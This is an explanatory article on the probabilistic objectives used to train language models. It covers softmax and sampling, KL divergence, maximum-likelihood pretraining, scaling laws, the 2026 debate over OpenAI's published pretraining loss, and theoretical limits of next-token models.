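# Probabilistic objectives in language model training: maximum likelihood in pretraining and reward with a divergence penalty in fine-tuning

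## A language model as a probability distribution

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible piece of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models and write by drawing from those probabilities, one small unit at a time. Developers train the models in stages, and in each stage an optimisation algorithm adjusts the network's parameters to increase a particular quantity. In the first stage, pretraining, that quantity is the log-likelihood of existing text, which is the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to it. In a later stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), it is a score learned from human judgements, minus a penalty for moving away from a fixed earlier version of the model. Both quantities are functions of the model's probability distribution over text.

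### From tokens to whole texts

Before the network sees any text, a program cuts it into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, puts the usual vocabulary at somewhere between ten thousand and a hundred thousand tokens. Given the tokens so far, the network condenses them into one vector of a few thousand numbers. It then compares that vector with a vector belonging to each token in the vocabulary, and the result is one score per token, called a logit. Scores can be any real numbers, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total:

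P(token v | text so far) = exp(z_v) / Σ_u exp(z_u)

where z_v is the score of token v and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary.

Suppose a prompt has only four possible replies, A, B, C and D, each one token long, with scores 2.30, 1.79, 1.10 and 0. The exponentials of these scores are about 10, 6, 3 and 1, which add up to 20, so the replies get probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. Adding the same constant to every score wouldn't change the probabilities, because it multiplies all the exponentials by the same factor. No reply can get a probability of exactly zero, however low its score.

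Real replies run to hundreds of tokens, and the chain rule of probability covers those. The probability of a whole text is the probability of its first token, times the probability of the second given the first, times the probability of the third given the first two, and so on:

P(w_1, …, w_T) = P(w_1) × P(w_2 | w_1) × … × P(w_T | w_1, …, w_{T−1})

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the example sentence "I really like chocolate". If each word is a token, and a model gives "really" a probability of 0.1 after "I", "like" 0.2 after "I really", and "chocolate" 0.05 after "I really like", then the probability of those three words given "I" is the product, 0.001. The vocabulary also includes a token that marks the end of a text. If the model had a nonzero chance of never generating this token, some of the probability would go to infinite strings, and the probabilities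 of all finite texts would add up to less than one.

The chain rule is an identity, so any distribution over texts factorises in this way, whatever the language is like. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10^470 possible texts of a hundred tokens, as Aboulalaâ calculates, which is too many to list their probabilities. But a model can compute the probability of any one of them from a hundred softmax outputs, which contain about five million numbers in total.

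### Sampling and temperature

To write a reply, the software draws a token at random according to the softmax probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the network again to draw the next one. By the chain rule, the resulting text is an exact sample from the model's distribution over whole texts.

Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, is not guaranteed to find the most probable text. Suppose the first token is X with probability 0.6 or Y with probability 0.4, and the most probable continuation has probability 0.3 after X and 0.9 after Y. Greedy decoding starts with X, so the text it produces has probability at most 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, while the most probable text starts with Y and has probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36.

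Temperature, written T, is a setting between these two procedures and beyond. The software divides every score by T before the softmax, which amounts to raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. At T = 0.5 the four toy replies move to 0.68, 0.25, 0.06 and 0.01; at T = 2 they move to 0.38, 0.29, 0.21 and 0.12. Towards zero the procedure becomes greedy decoding, and at very high temperatures every token becomes equally likely. The ranking never changes. (Applying T at each token is not the same as raising the probability of the whole text to the power 1/T, since the rescaling differs from one context to the next.)

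Temperature alone never removes the tail of implausible tokens. According to Aboulalaâ, the tail typically holds a few percent of the total probability at each step. At 3 percent, a text of 500 tokens will almost certainly contain at least one token from the tail, and the model then conditions everything that follows on it. Most deployed systems therefore also truncate the distribution. In top-p sampling, for instance, the software keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to some threshold, drops the rest and rescales. The programming interfaces of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all default to T = 1, and several frontier models now allow no other setting. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that publishes its models, documents T = 0.6 with a top-p threshold of 0.95. So the text that users read often comes from a sharpened version of the distribution that training produced, and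 measurements of that text do not exactly describe the model.

### The training stages, and two names for one network

The standard account of the training stages goes back to InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, and Lambert (2025) describes it in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Pretraining fits the network to a very large body of text and yields the base model, which only continues the text it is given. After "What is the capital of France?" it may well continue with a question about the capital of Germany. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss function on example conversations (about 10,000 for InstructGPT), but counts only the tokens of the replies. Human raters then compare pairs of replies, and developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, a network that scores any reply. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes replies to new prompts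 (31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts probability towards the replies that scored well. Recipes in 2026 have more rounds. Most add reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), which replaces the reward model with an automatic check, such as comparing a sum with the known answer. Some also train several specialist models and then distil them into one.

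Researchers call the network a generative model through the end of supervised fine-tuning. Once reinforcement learning starts, they call it a policy, usually written π_θ, where θ stands for the parameters. The architecture and sampling method stay the same. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each available action in each state. In RLHF, the prompt is the state and the complete reply is the action, so the episode ends after one action.

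Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, contrast a generative model, which should reproduce a varied distribution, with a policy, which should pick the best action. On the toy prompt, if people in the training text reply A half the time, a good generative model also replies A half the time. If a reward model scores A highest, the policy with the greatest expected score replies A every time, even if the other three replies are nearly as good. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse. They stress that it would happen even with a perfect reward and perfect optimisation, because expected reward does not favour variety. The penalty in RLHF changes the optimum from a single best reply to a spread-out target distribution.

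### Entropy, cross-entropy and KL divergence

Both that penalty and the pretraining loss are based on comparing two distributions. The comparison requires three definitions, which use natural logarithms, so the quantities are measured in nats.

The entropy of a distribution p is the average of −ln p(x) over draws from p, and it measures how spread out p is. For the toy prompt, the entropy is 1.14 nats. Its exponential is 3.1, so the choice among the four unequally likely replies is as uncertain as a choice among 3.1 equally likely ones. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 reduces the entropy to 0.81 nats, and raising the temperature to 2 increases it to 1.31 nats.

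Cross-entropy is the average of −ln q(x) when x is drawn from p and q is a second distribution. When p is a body of text and q is a language model, the average per token is the cross-entropy loss, or log-perplexity, and its exponential is the perplexity. In the chocolate example, the three tokens have an average negative log-probability of 2.30, so the perplexity is 10. Raschka notes that OpenAI published a record of its base models on this measure in November 2026, and that it measures next-token prediction, not success at tasks.

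Cross-entropy can never fall below the entropy of p. The excess is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

KL(p || q) = Σ_x p(x) ln( p(x) / q(x) )

The divergence is zero when p and q are the same distribution and positive otherwise. Its value depends on which distribution comes first, so it is not a true distance, although people often call it one. Let u be the uniform distribution over the four toy replies, which gives each a probability of 0.25. The last two columns give each reply's contribution to the two divergences.

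| Reply | p | u | p ln(p/u) | u ln(u/p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.35 | −0.17 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.25 | −0.08 | 0.13 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.25 | −0.08 | 0.40 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.31 |

KL(p || u) is 0.24 and KL(u || p) is 0.31. The first divergence comes mostly from A, which p produces often and u assigns too little probability. The second comes mainly from D, which u produces five times as often as p does.

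### What each direction penalises

When p is a target and q a model meant to match it, KL(p || q) is the forward KL and KL(q || p) the reverse KL. They differ most when one distribution gives no probability to a reply that the other sometimes produces. If a model copies the toy target but never replies D, sharing D's 5 percent among the other replies in proportion, its reverse KL is only 0.05 but its forward KL is infinite. If a model instead copies the target but gives 1 percent of its probability to a fifth reply, E, which the target never produces, its forward KL is 0.01 and its reverse KL is infinite. Softmax rules out exact zeros in a model, so in practice these infinite values are replaced by large ones. Forward KL still penalises a model for giving too little probability to what the target produces, while reverse KL penalises it for producing what the target makes rare.

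The direction of the divergence affects the optimum only when the model cannot match the target exactly, since both directions are zero at an exact match. Suppose replies to some prompt differ only in length. Half of the target's replies cluster around 400 words and half around 700, each cluster forming a bell curve with a standard deviation of 50 words, but the model can form only one bell curve.

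Forward KL is smallest when the curve has the target's own mean and variance, which puts its centre at 550 words and its standard deviation at 158. That model covers both clusters, but a quarter of its replies have between 500 and 600 words, compared with about 2 percent of the target's. Reverse KL is smallest when the curve sits almost exactly on either cluster and leaves the other uncovered. Forward KL is 0.46 for the broad curve and 8.3 for the narrow one, while reverse KL is 0.94 for the broad curve and 0.69 for the narrow one. Researchers call the behaviour of forward KL mode-covering and that of reverse KL mode-seeking. *Explain in Your Own Words* (2026), a paper on distillation (training one model to imitate another), includes the same picture with a two-peaked teacher and a one-peaked student.

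Lambert warns that this picture does not carry straight over to language models, because it assumes a model with one peak and a pretrained language model has many. Reinforcement learning works with reverse KL, which can move one of those peaks towards the new target and leave the rest alone, so it need not wipe out what the model could do before. Forward KL can pull probability away from old skills as it stretches the model to cover new data. Lambert cites experiments by Chen and colleagues from 2025 in which models trained with reinforcement learning forgot less than those trained with supervised fine-tuning and learned the new task at least as well.

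Some papers use the terms "forward KL" and "reverse KL" with the starting model as the target instead of an ideal distribution. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) does this when comparing penalties for training on mathematics problems. Reverse KL worked better in that comparison, which used a small model of 1.7 billion parameters. The paper tentatively suggests that forward KL kept the entropy higher than was useful.

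Which direction of KL divergence a training stage uses depends largely on what its developers have available. Forward KL is an average over samples from the target, and reverse KL is an average over samples from the model. Both kinds of sample are available in distillation, where the target is a teacher model. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, describe how training on the teacher's replies minimises forward KL, while having the teacher grade the student's own replies minimises reverse KL. In RLHF, developers have no samples from the target, but the reward model can score whatever the policy writes, which suits reverse KL. In pretraining, they have plenty of human text but cannot look up how probable any of it was, which leaves forward KL.

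## Pretraining as maximum likelihood

Developers fit a language model to its pretraining texts by maximum likelihood, a general statistical method that Ronald Fisher developed in the 1910s and 1920s. The method selects the distribution, among all those the model can express, that makes the observed data most probable.

### From likelihood to KL divergence

Let the training collection consist of M texts, x_1 to x_M, and treat them as independent draws. The probability that a model P_θ generates all of them is the product of their separate probabilities. As a function of the parameters θ, this product is the likelihood. For any real collection it is too small a number for a computer to store, so the training program works with its logarithm, which turns the product into a sum and peaks at the same θ:

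log-likelihood(θ) = Σ_i ln P_θ(x_i)

Dividing by M and flipping the sign gives an average to minimise:

L(θ) = −(1/M) Σ_i ln P_θ(x_i)

If p is the distribution that picks one of the M texts at random, then L is the cross-entropy between p and the model. For each text, −ln P_θ(x) equals −ln p(x) plus ln(p(x) / P_θ(x)). Averaging over p turns the first part into the entropy of the data, H(p), and the second into a KL divergence:

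L(θ) = H(p) + KL(p || P_θ)

The entropy depends only on the data and, as Huang and colleagues point out, has no effect on the gradient. Training can reduce only the second term, the forward KL from the data to the model.

Suppose the collection contains twenty replies to the toy prompt: ten A's, six B's, three C's and one D. A model that gives each letter a probability of 0.25 has a log-likelihood of −27.7, or a loss of 1.39 nats per reply. A model that gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05 has a log-likelihood of −22.8, or a loss of 1.14, and makes the twenty replies about 130 times as probable. Its loss equals the entropy of the data, so no model can have a lower loss on these replies. The uniform model's extra 0.24 nats are its KL divergence from the data.

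Whole documents hardly ever repeat, so p gives each of the M texts a probability of 1/M and everything else zero, and a network with enough capacity could minimise L by memorising the collection. With a billion documents of a thousand tokens each, its loss would be ln(10⁹) / 1,000, or about 0.02 nats per token, but its loss on any new document would be infinite. Developers want a small divergence from the wider distribution that the documents came from, so they show the network most documents only once or a few times, which makes each batch act roughly as a fresh sample from that distribution. They also measure the loss on texts held out of training.

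### One training step

The chain rule splits the loss on a text into one term per token. If the last three words of "I really like chocolate" have probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.05, their losses are −ln 0.1 = 2.30, −ln 0.2 = 1.61 and −ln 0.05 = 3.00, which add up to 6.91. The network receives the true sentence and, at each position, outputs a distribution over the next token given the tokens before it. In a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all large language models, no position has access to later ones, so a single pass can compute all the predictions.

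The prefix always comes from the training text. For example, the model predicts "like" after "I really" even though it gave "really" a probability of only 0.1 and would usually have generated a different word there.

Now take the last position, after "I really like", and suppose that the vocabulary has only four tokens: "it", "you", "to" and "chocolate", with the toy scores 2.30, 1.79, 1.10 and 0. If y is the true next token, the loss in terms of the scores is

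loss = −ln P(y) = −z_y + ln Σ_u exp(z_u)

The derivative of the second part with respect to a score z_v is exp(z_v) / Σ_u exp(z_u), which is the softmax probability P(v). The first part contributes −1 for the true token and nothing for the others. So the gradient on the scores is

P(v) − 1 if v is the true token, and P(v) if it is any other token.

The table gives these gradients, and what happens if each score moves by exactly the amount of its gradient in the opposite direction.

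| Next token | Probability | Gradient on score | New score | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| it | 0.500 | +0.50 | 1.80 | 0.387 |
| you | 0.300 | +0.30 | 1.49 | 0.284 |
| to | 0.150 | +0.15 | 0.95 | 0.165 |
| chocolate (true) | 0.050 | −0.95 | 0.95 | 0.165 |

The loss at this position drops from 3.00 to 1.80. The gradients add up to zero, so whatever the true token's score gains, the other scores lose between them, and the most probable wrong token loses most. ("To" ends up slightly more probable although its score fell, because the scores of "it" and "you" fell further.)

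A real training step changes the scores much less. The scores are outputs of the network, so the optimiser can change them only through the parameters. An algorithm called backpropagation works out how each parameter affects each score. The program averages the resulting gradients over a batch that may hold millions of tokens, so one sentence about chocolate has very little effect. The optimiser then changes every parameter slightly to reduce the loss.

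The averaging also determines where training settles. Suppose the context "I really like" occurs many times and "chocolate" follows it one time in twenty. When the model gives "chocolate" a probability of 0.05, one occurrence in twenty pushes its score up by 0.95 and the other nineteen push it down by 0.05 each, so the pushes cancel. In general, the average gradient on a score is the predicted probability minus the frequency in the text, so it is zero only when the two are equal. Long contexts almost never repeat word for word, so to reach a low loss on new text, the network has to apply what it learns from one context to similar ones.

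### Supervised fine-tuning uses the same objective

In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on pairs of a prompt x and a chosen reply y instead of web text, and minimise the average of −ln P_θ(y | x). This loss decomposes in the same way as the pretraining loss. Huang and colleagues derive it as the forward KL from the chosen replies to the model's replies, averaged over prompts, plus the entropy of the chosen replies given their prompts. The token gradient is also the same as in pretraining.

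Supervised fine-tuning changes the distribution that the model approaches from the web's mix of continuations to the replies that the developers' writers chose to give. Each prompt usually has only one reply, so the dataset's entropy term is zero and the loss reaches its exact minimum when the model gives that reply a probability of one. Only limited training and the overlap between similar prompts keep the model from approaching this minimum.

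### Log loss as a proper scoring rule

Forecasters used the logarithm to score probabilities before language models existed. A scoring rule assigns a loss to a forecast q once the outcome y is known. The rule is proper if a forecaster who believes p minimizes their expected loss by reporting q = p, and strictly proper if every other report has a higher expected loss.

Log loss, −ln q(y), is strictly proper. Under p its average is H(p) + KL(p || q), so it is enough to show that the divergence is never negative. For any positive number t, ln t ≤ t − 1, with equality only at t = 1. Putting t = q(x)/p(x) and averaging over p gives

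−KL(p || q) = Σ p(x) ln( q(x)/p(x) ) ≤ Σ q(x) − Σ p(x) ≤ 0

where the sums run over the outcomes to which p gives some probability. Equality holds only if q and p agree everywhere.

Many reasonable-looking rules fail this test. Suppose the loss were 1 − q(y), the probability the forecaster gave to the wrong outcomes. On the toy prompt, reporting the true probabilities gives an average loss of 0.635, while putting all the probability on A gives only 0.5. A model trained with this rule would answer A every time, much like the policy that maximises expected reward.

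Squared error is also strictly proper, so propriety alone doesn't explain the choice of log loss, which has two further advantages. With three or more possible outcomes, it is essentially the only strictly proper rule that depends only on the probability given to the outcome that occurred, so the loss is the same however the remaining probability is divided among the other 50,000 tokens. And since the logarithm turns products into sums, the losses on the individual tokens add up to the loss on the whole text.

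The loss rewards honest predictions only in the narrow sense that it is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text, whether or not the text is true. If 30 percent of the pages that answer a question make the same mistake, the best prediction gives that mistake a probability of 30 percent. Context can improve the prediction, since the mistake may be rare after a textbook-style paragraph and common after a forum-style one, but the objective still does not distinguish mistakes from correct answers.

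### Prediction as compression

The same number measures how far a model can compress a text. Arithmetic coding, a standard compression method, starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and gives each possible next token a share equal to its probability. "Really" gets a tenth of the interval, "like" a fifth of that tenth, and "chocolate" a twentieth of what remains, leaving an interval of length 0.001. Any number in that interval identifies all three words, and ten or eleven binary digits are enough to specify one. The recipient runs the same network to reconstruct the intervals and recover the words.

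In general, the message takes about −log₂ P(x) bits, which is the loss on the whole text in nats divided by 0.693. The 6.91 nats in the chocolate example equal 9.97 bits. Claude Shannon proved in 1948 that no code can have a shorter average length than the entropy of the source. KL(p || P_θ) is therefore the average number of extra bits a compressor uses because its probabilities are wrong.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, starts an account of modern AI from this equivalence. Pachocki describes most other techniques as ways of harnessing the intelligence that comes from training a compressor, or equivalently a predictor, on a very large dataset. *Training LLMs over Neurally Compressed Text* (2024) cites a result in which Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, compressed passages of Wikipedia to a twelfth of their size, or about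 0.67 bits per byte. That figure excludes the size of the model, which takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, compared with one gigabyte for the file the passages came from.

### Which losses are comparable

Bits per byte solves a problem with the usual loss per token, which is that developers cut text up differently. Take a passage of 1,000 bytes that two models compress equally well, to 600 bits or 416 nats. If one tokenizer cuts it into 250 tokens and the other into 200, the first model has a loss of 1.66 per token and the second 2.08. The second looks 25 percent worse, although the two assign the passage the same probability. Dividing the total by the number of bytes puts both at 0.6:

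bits per byte = (loss per token × number of tokens) / (0.693 × number of bytes)

*Know Your Limits* (2025) uses this scale to compare two models from different companies. On excerpts from the Pile, a public collection of mixed text, DeepSeek V3 reaches 0.55 bits per byte and Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, reaches 0.54.

These results do not show that both compress much better than Chinchilla's 0.67, because the Pile and Wikipedia are different texts with different entropies, and the Chinchilla test used passages of only 2,048 bytes, which leave a model little context to predict from. Even on one subject, results from a single test set can be misleading. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) built the Paloma benchmark to measure loss separately on 546 domains of English and code, from individual Reddit forums to programming languages, rather than assume that a model's fit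 to one domain carries over to the rest.

A model's loss depends as much on its training data as on the test data. A model that trained on a lot of code will have a lower loss on code than an equally good model that trained mostly on novels. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, faced this problem when they trained small models using different combinations of model designs and public text collections from between 2019 and 2025. A fixed test text would have favoured the collections that resembled it, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks instead of comparing their losses, which made the results noisier. At their largest training budget, better data had improved efficiency by a factor of 12.0 and better model designs by 3.7. If the ratio is similar for large models, most of the progress in pretraining has come from better data, and changes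 in data make losses hard to compare. Patel and Han suspect, however, that data quality matters less for large models.

### Scaling laws

For one developer with one tokenizer and one dataset, these problems mostly disappear, and the loss becomes very useful. It falls so regularly as models grow that developers can fit a curve to small training runs and read off the result of a large one. The best-known curve is the one that DeepMind researchers fitted in 2022, in the work that produced Chinchilla:

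L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. DeepMind's fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406, B = 411, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the second term is 0.08 and the third is 0.16, for a predicted loss of 1.94 nats per token. Doubling both N and D, which takes about four times the computation, would lower the predicted loss only to 1.89.

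E, the irreducible term, corresponds to the entropy in the decomposition above, and the other two terms correspond to the KL divergence that remains because the model and the data are finite. The correspondence is loose because nobody can measure the entropy of human text directly, and E is only the value at which a fitted curve levels off, far beyond any model in the fit. Researchers at Epoch AI refitted the same experiments in 2024 and got 1.82 for E. E would also include the loss from any regularity in the text that this kind of network cannot capture at any size.

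Forecasting the loss is useful only if the loss correlates with something people care about, and for base models it largely does. Du (2024) compared models on twelve sets of tasks and found that those with the same pretraining loss performed about equally well, even when they differed in size and amount of training data. A smooth decline in loss can still produce an abrupt gain in ability. On some tasks, performance stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell below a threshold, which was the same for all of those tasks.

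### OpenAI's record and the break in 2026

Leading companies used to keep their models' losses secret. On 22 November 2026, to support a proposal that developers pace their work by shared limits, Pachocki published the log-perplexity of OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5. The series covers 13 models, all evaluated on one fixed held-out dataset from OpenAI's codebase. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main values: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, below 0.8 for later models, and about 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

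The exponentials of these numbers are 2.7, 2.5, 2.2 and 2.1. At an average token of OpenAI's code, GPT-3.5 was therefore about as uncertain as someone choosing among 2.7 equally likely options, and four years later the newest model was about as uncertain as someone choosing among 2.1. The newest model (0.76) would compress the same code into a message one sixth shorter than GPT-4's. Over a thousand tokens, the gap of 0.15 nats per token between these two models adds up to 150 nats, so the newest model assigns the true text about 10^65 times the probability that GPT-4 does.

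Most of the fall is recent. Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the series in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the research organisation METR. They left out a model that OpenAI uses only internally. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. At those rates, it fell by roughly 0.07 in the more than three years from GPT-3.5 to February 2026 and by roughly 0.12 in the following nine months.

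A scaling law alone does not predict this. If computation grows by a constant factor each year, the reducible part of the loss shrinks by a constant fraction, so the yearly falls should get smaller. Something else must have changed, in the amount of computation, the data or the methods. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years, and that a model from around March 2026 then put two years of accumulated research into use at once, with larger training runs soon after. This fits the observation in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss as GPT-4, released nearly three years earlier, and that improvement resumed with GPT-5.3. On gw's reading, part of the steep slope is catching up, so one should not extrapolate it far.

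The slope is also uncertain. METR's estimates range from about four to ten times the earlier rate, depending on how the trend is fitted, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). OpenAI admits that the held-out dataset is small, and the researcher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts this but mentions another possible flaw, that the early values may come from a different tokenizer. OpenAI moved from a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens to one of about 200,000 with GPT-4o. Longer tokens carry more nats each, so without a correction, GPT-4o and its successors would look worse than they were compared with GPT-4. This would hide some progress in 2024 but could not create a break in 2026.

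*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published in response on 4 December, provides a partial check with Anthropic's own loss curve. Its values come from different data, so only the slopes can be compared with OpenAI's. Techkoll reports that, in METR's view, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change was less marked, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat. The acceleration is therefore probably real, but its sharpness is at least partly specific to OpenAI.

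### Equal loss, unequal capability

Techkoll describes two benchmark indices, one from Epoch AI and one from METR, that each combine many tests into a single score. Neither shows the break that appears in OpenAI's loss in early 2026, as they should if loss tracked capability closely.

Kaplan's explanation is that loss describes the network as pretraining leaves it and takes no account of the reinforcement learning that follows. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, gives these figures for four OpenAI models:

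| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI trained o1 and o3 with large-scale reinforcement learning to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Between GPT-4o and o3, the index rises by 22 points while the loss hardly changes, and Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. Of the four OpenAI models, GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss but ranks third on the index. Anthropic's models follow a similar pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly the same loss but score 130, 133 and 140.

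This is consistent with Du's finding, which concerned base models. GPT-4.5, which is much larger than GPT-4o and lacks the long reasoning of o1 and o3, has a lower loss than GPT-4o and scores 10 points higher. Pachocki also acknowledges the gap. According to overfeed.news, the OpenAI post states that chain-of-thought reasoning does not reduce a model's perplexity. A model that works through a problem over thousands of tokens can reach answers it could not have predicted in one step, but the loss on a fixed text measures only single-step predictions. Researchers at METR have suggested that this also explains why the indices show no break in 2026. Models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, so benchmark scores could keep rising in the years when OpenAI's loss stayed flat.

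How much progress the loss misses is easier to estimate for models whose weights are public, since anyone can measure their losses on the same text. In November 2026 Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, took 19 such reasoning models, with releases from January 2025 to July 2026 and between 8 billion and a trillion parameters. Ivanov computed each base model's log-perplexity on text newer than any of the models' training data, corrected it for the tokenizer, and fitted a linear formula:

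capability score = a + b × (log-perplexity of the base model) + c × (release date)

The score is Epoch AI's index. The formula accounts for 90 percent of the variance, and the estimate of c is 6.9 points a year (95 percent confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). Of two models with equally good base models, the one released a year later therefore scores about seven points higher. The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year in total, so 52 percent of that pace (interval 35 to 75) would remain if the loss did not change.

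The sample has only nineteen models, and release date is a proxy for everything that improved over those eighteen months without lowering the loss, so reinforcement learning may not account for all seven points. Ivanov also doubts how far the result applies to the leading closed models. But the result held whether the test text was code, web pages or a miscellaneous mixture. This counts against one of Ord's objections to OpenAI's chart, that newer models train on more code and so have an unfair advantage on a test made of code.

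The loss can also greatly understate a model's capability. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. Such a model could still prove theorems and write software with little difficulty. But it assigns probability zero to the first Z in the test text, so the loss on that term is −ln 0, which is infinite, and the average loss is infinite too.

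Softmax never outputs an exact zero, but a tiny probability can also raise the loss a lot. Suppose one token in a thousand contains a Z and the model gives each of these a probability of 10^−100. Each one then has a loss of 230 nats, which adds 0.23 to the average loss per token, as much as the improvement from GPT-3.5 to OpenAI's model at 0.76. Larsen and colleagues expect auditors to catch anything so crude. They are less sure about changes a company might make for good reasons, such as using an unusual tokenizer or training the network to predict several tokens at once, which could raise the measured loss without making the model less capable.

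## What maximum likelihood assumes about the output distribution

The loss equals the entropy of the data plus a KL divergence for any data and any model. We need six further assumptions to conclude that training brings the model close to the distribution the text came from. These assumptions differ greatly in how badly they fail and in how much their failure matters.

### The texts are independent draws from one distribution

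The likelihood of a collection of texts is the product of their probabilities only if the texts are independent. Web pages are not independent, because news sites reprint the same agency story and forum users quote each other. A page with a hundred copies therefore counts a hundred times in the loss but provides only as much evidence as a single copy. Developers reduce this problem by deleting near-duplicates before training.

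There is also no single distribution to draw from, because developers choose how much of the collection is code, web pages or books. This choice matters most when the context does not reveal the source. Suppose a prefix is equally common in code and prose, and the next token is "return" 40 percent of the time in code and never in prose. A model that fits a collection with 10 percent code correctly gives "return" a probability of 0.04, and one that fits a collection with 50 percent code correctly gives it 0.20. If the prefix instead clearly came from code, both models would give "return" a probability of 0.40.

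Users' prompts come from yet another distribution. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) lists this shift among the causes of errors. A question such as whether a pound of feathers is heavier than a pound of lead may be rare in the training text, and some models get it wrong.

### The model family contains that distribution

Statisticians call a distribution realizable if some setting of the model's parameters reproduces it exactly. If no setting does, the model is misspecified, and training can at best find the setting with the smallest forward KL. The trigram models of the 1980s and 1990s, which predict each word from the two before it, show how large the remaining error can be. Kalai and colleagues give the example of the sentences "She lost it and was completely out of her mind" and "He lost it and was completely out of his mind". A trigram model must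 predict "her" or "his" from "out of" alone, so if the two beginnings are equally common, at least half of its completions are wrong.

Transformers can use the whole prefix, but their last layer imposes a restriction known as the softmax bottleneck. The score of token v in context c is a dot product, u_v · h_c, between a vector for the token and a vector for the context, so

ln P(v | c) = u_v · h_c − ln Z_c

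where Z_c is the softmax total. Imagine a table of these log-probabilities with a row for every context and a column for every token. If the vectors have d components, the table has rank at most d + 1, which means that every row is a weighted sum of the same d + 1 rows.

With d = 1, each token has a single number, and among any three tokens one number lies between the other two (or ties with one of them). Multiplying by h_c can make either outer token the most probable of the three, but never the middle one, so the middle token can't have a probability above one half in any context. Real models use vectors with a few thousand components and have a vocabulary many times larger. They can represent far more tables, but still only a small fraction of all possible ones. How much this limit worsens the fit depends on how far the true table is from one of low rank. The effect is probably greatest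 for small models, whose vectors are short.

### Some distributions have no compact next-token form

*Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* (Lin, Jaech and colleagues, 2021) proves a limit that a wider last layer does not remove. Its example is a language in which each text is a logical formula followed by an assignment of true (1) and false (0) that satisfies it. One such text is the formula "(A1 or not A2 or A3) and (A1 or not A4)" followed by 1101. Substituting the values into the formula shows whether a text is valid. Lin and colleagues write everything in binary and give a valid text of length n the weight (1/3)^(n+1) and every other text zero, so a short program can compute the weight of any text.

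A next-token model has a harder task, because at the end of the formula it must output the probability that the next digit is 1, which is the share of satisfying assignments that begin with 1. Even deciding whether that share is above zero means solving satisfiability, an NP-complete problem. To test whether a formula F has any solution, one can build a new formula, "either A1 is false, or A1 is true and the other variables satisfy F". The new formula always has a solution, and it has one beginning with 1 exactly when F has a solution. A fast and accurate next-token model would therefore decide satisfiability quickly.

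The theorem assumes that NP is not contained in P/poly, a stronger form of P ≠ NP that is widely believed but unproved. Under this assumption, no next-token model whose size and running time grow only polynomially with the length of the text can represent this distribution or even match its support. A further theorem gives a distribution for which no such model can approximate the nonzero next-token probabilities to within a constant factor. These limits hold even if the parameters come from unlimited data and computation, so better training does not help. An exponentially large model would avoid these limits by storing every answer in a table.

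*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) gives the example of texts that state a large number and then its two prime factors. A program can generate them easily by choosing the primes first and multiplying. A next-token model has to write the product first and then find its factors. If factoring is as hard as cryptographers assume, then for long enough numbers, every efficient next-token model is at a statistical distance of at least 0.99 from the distribution of these texts. A distance of 1 would mean no overlap.

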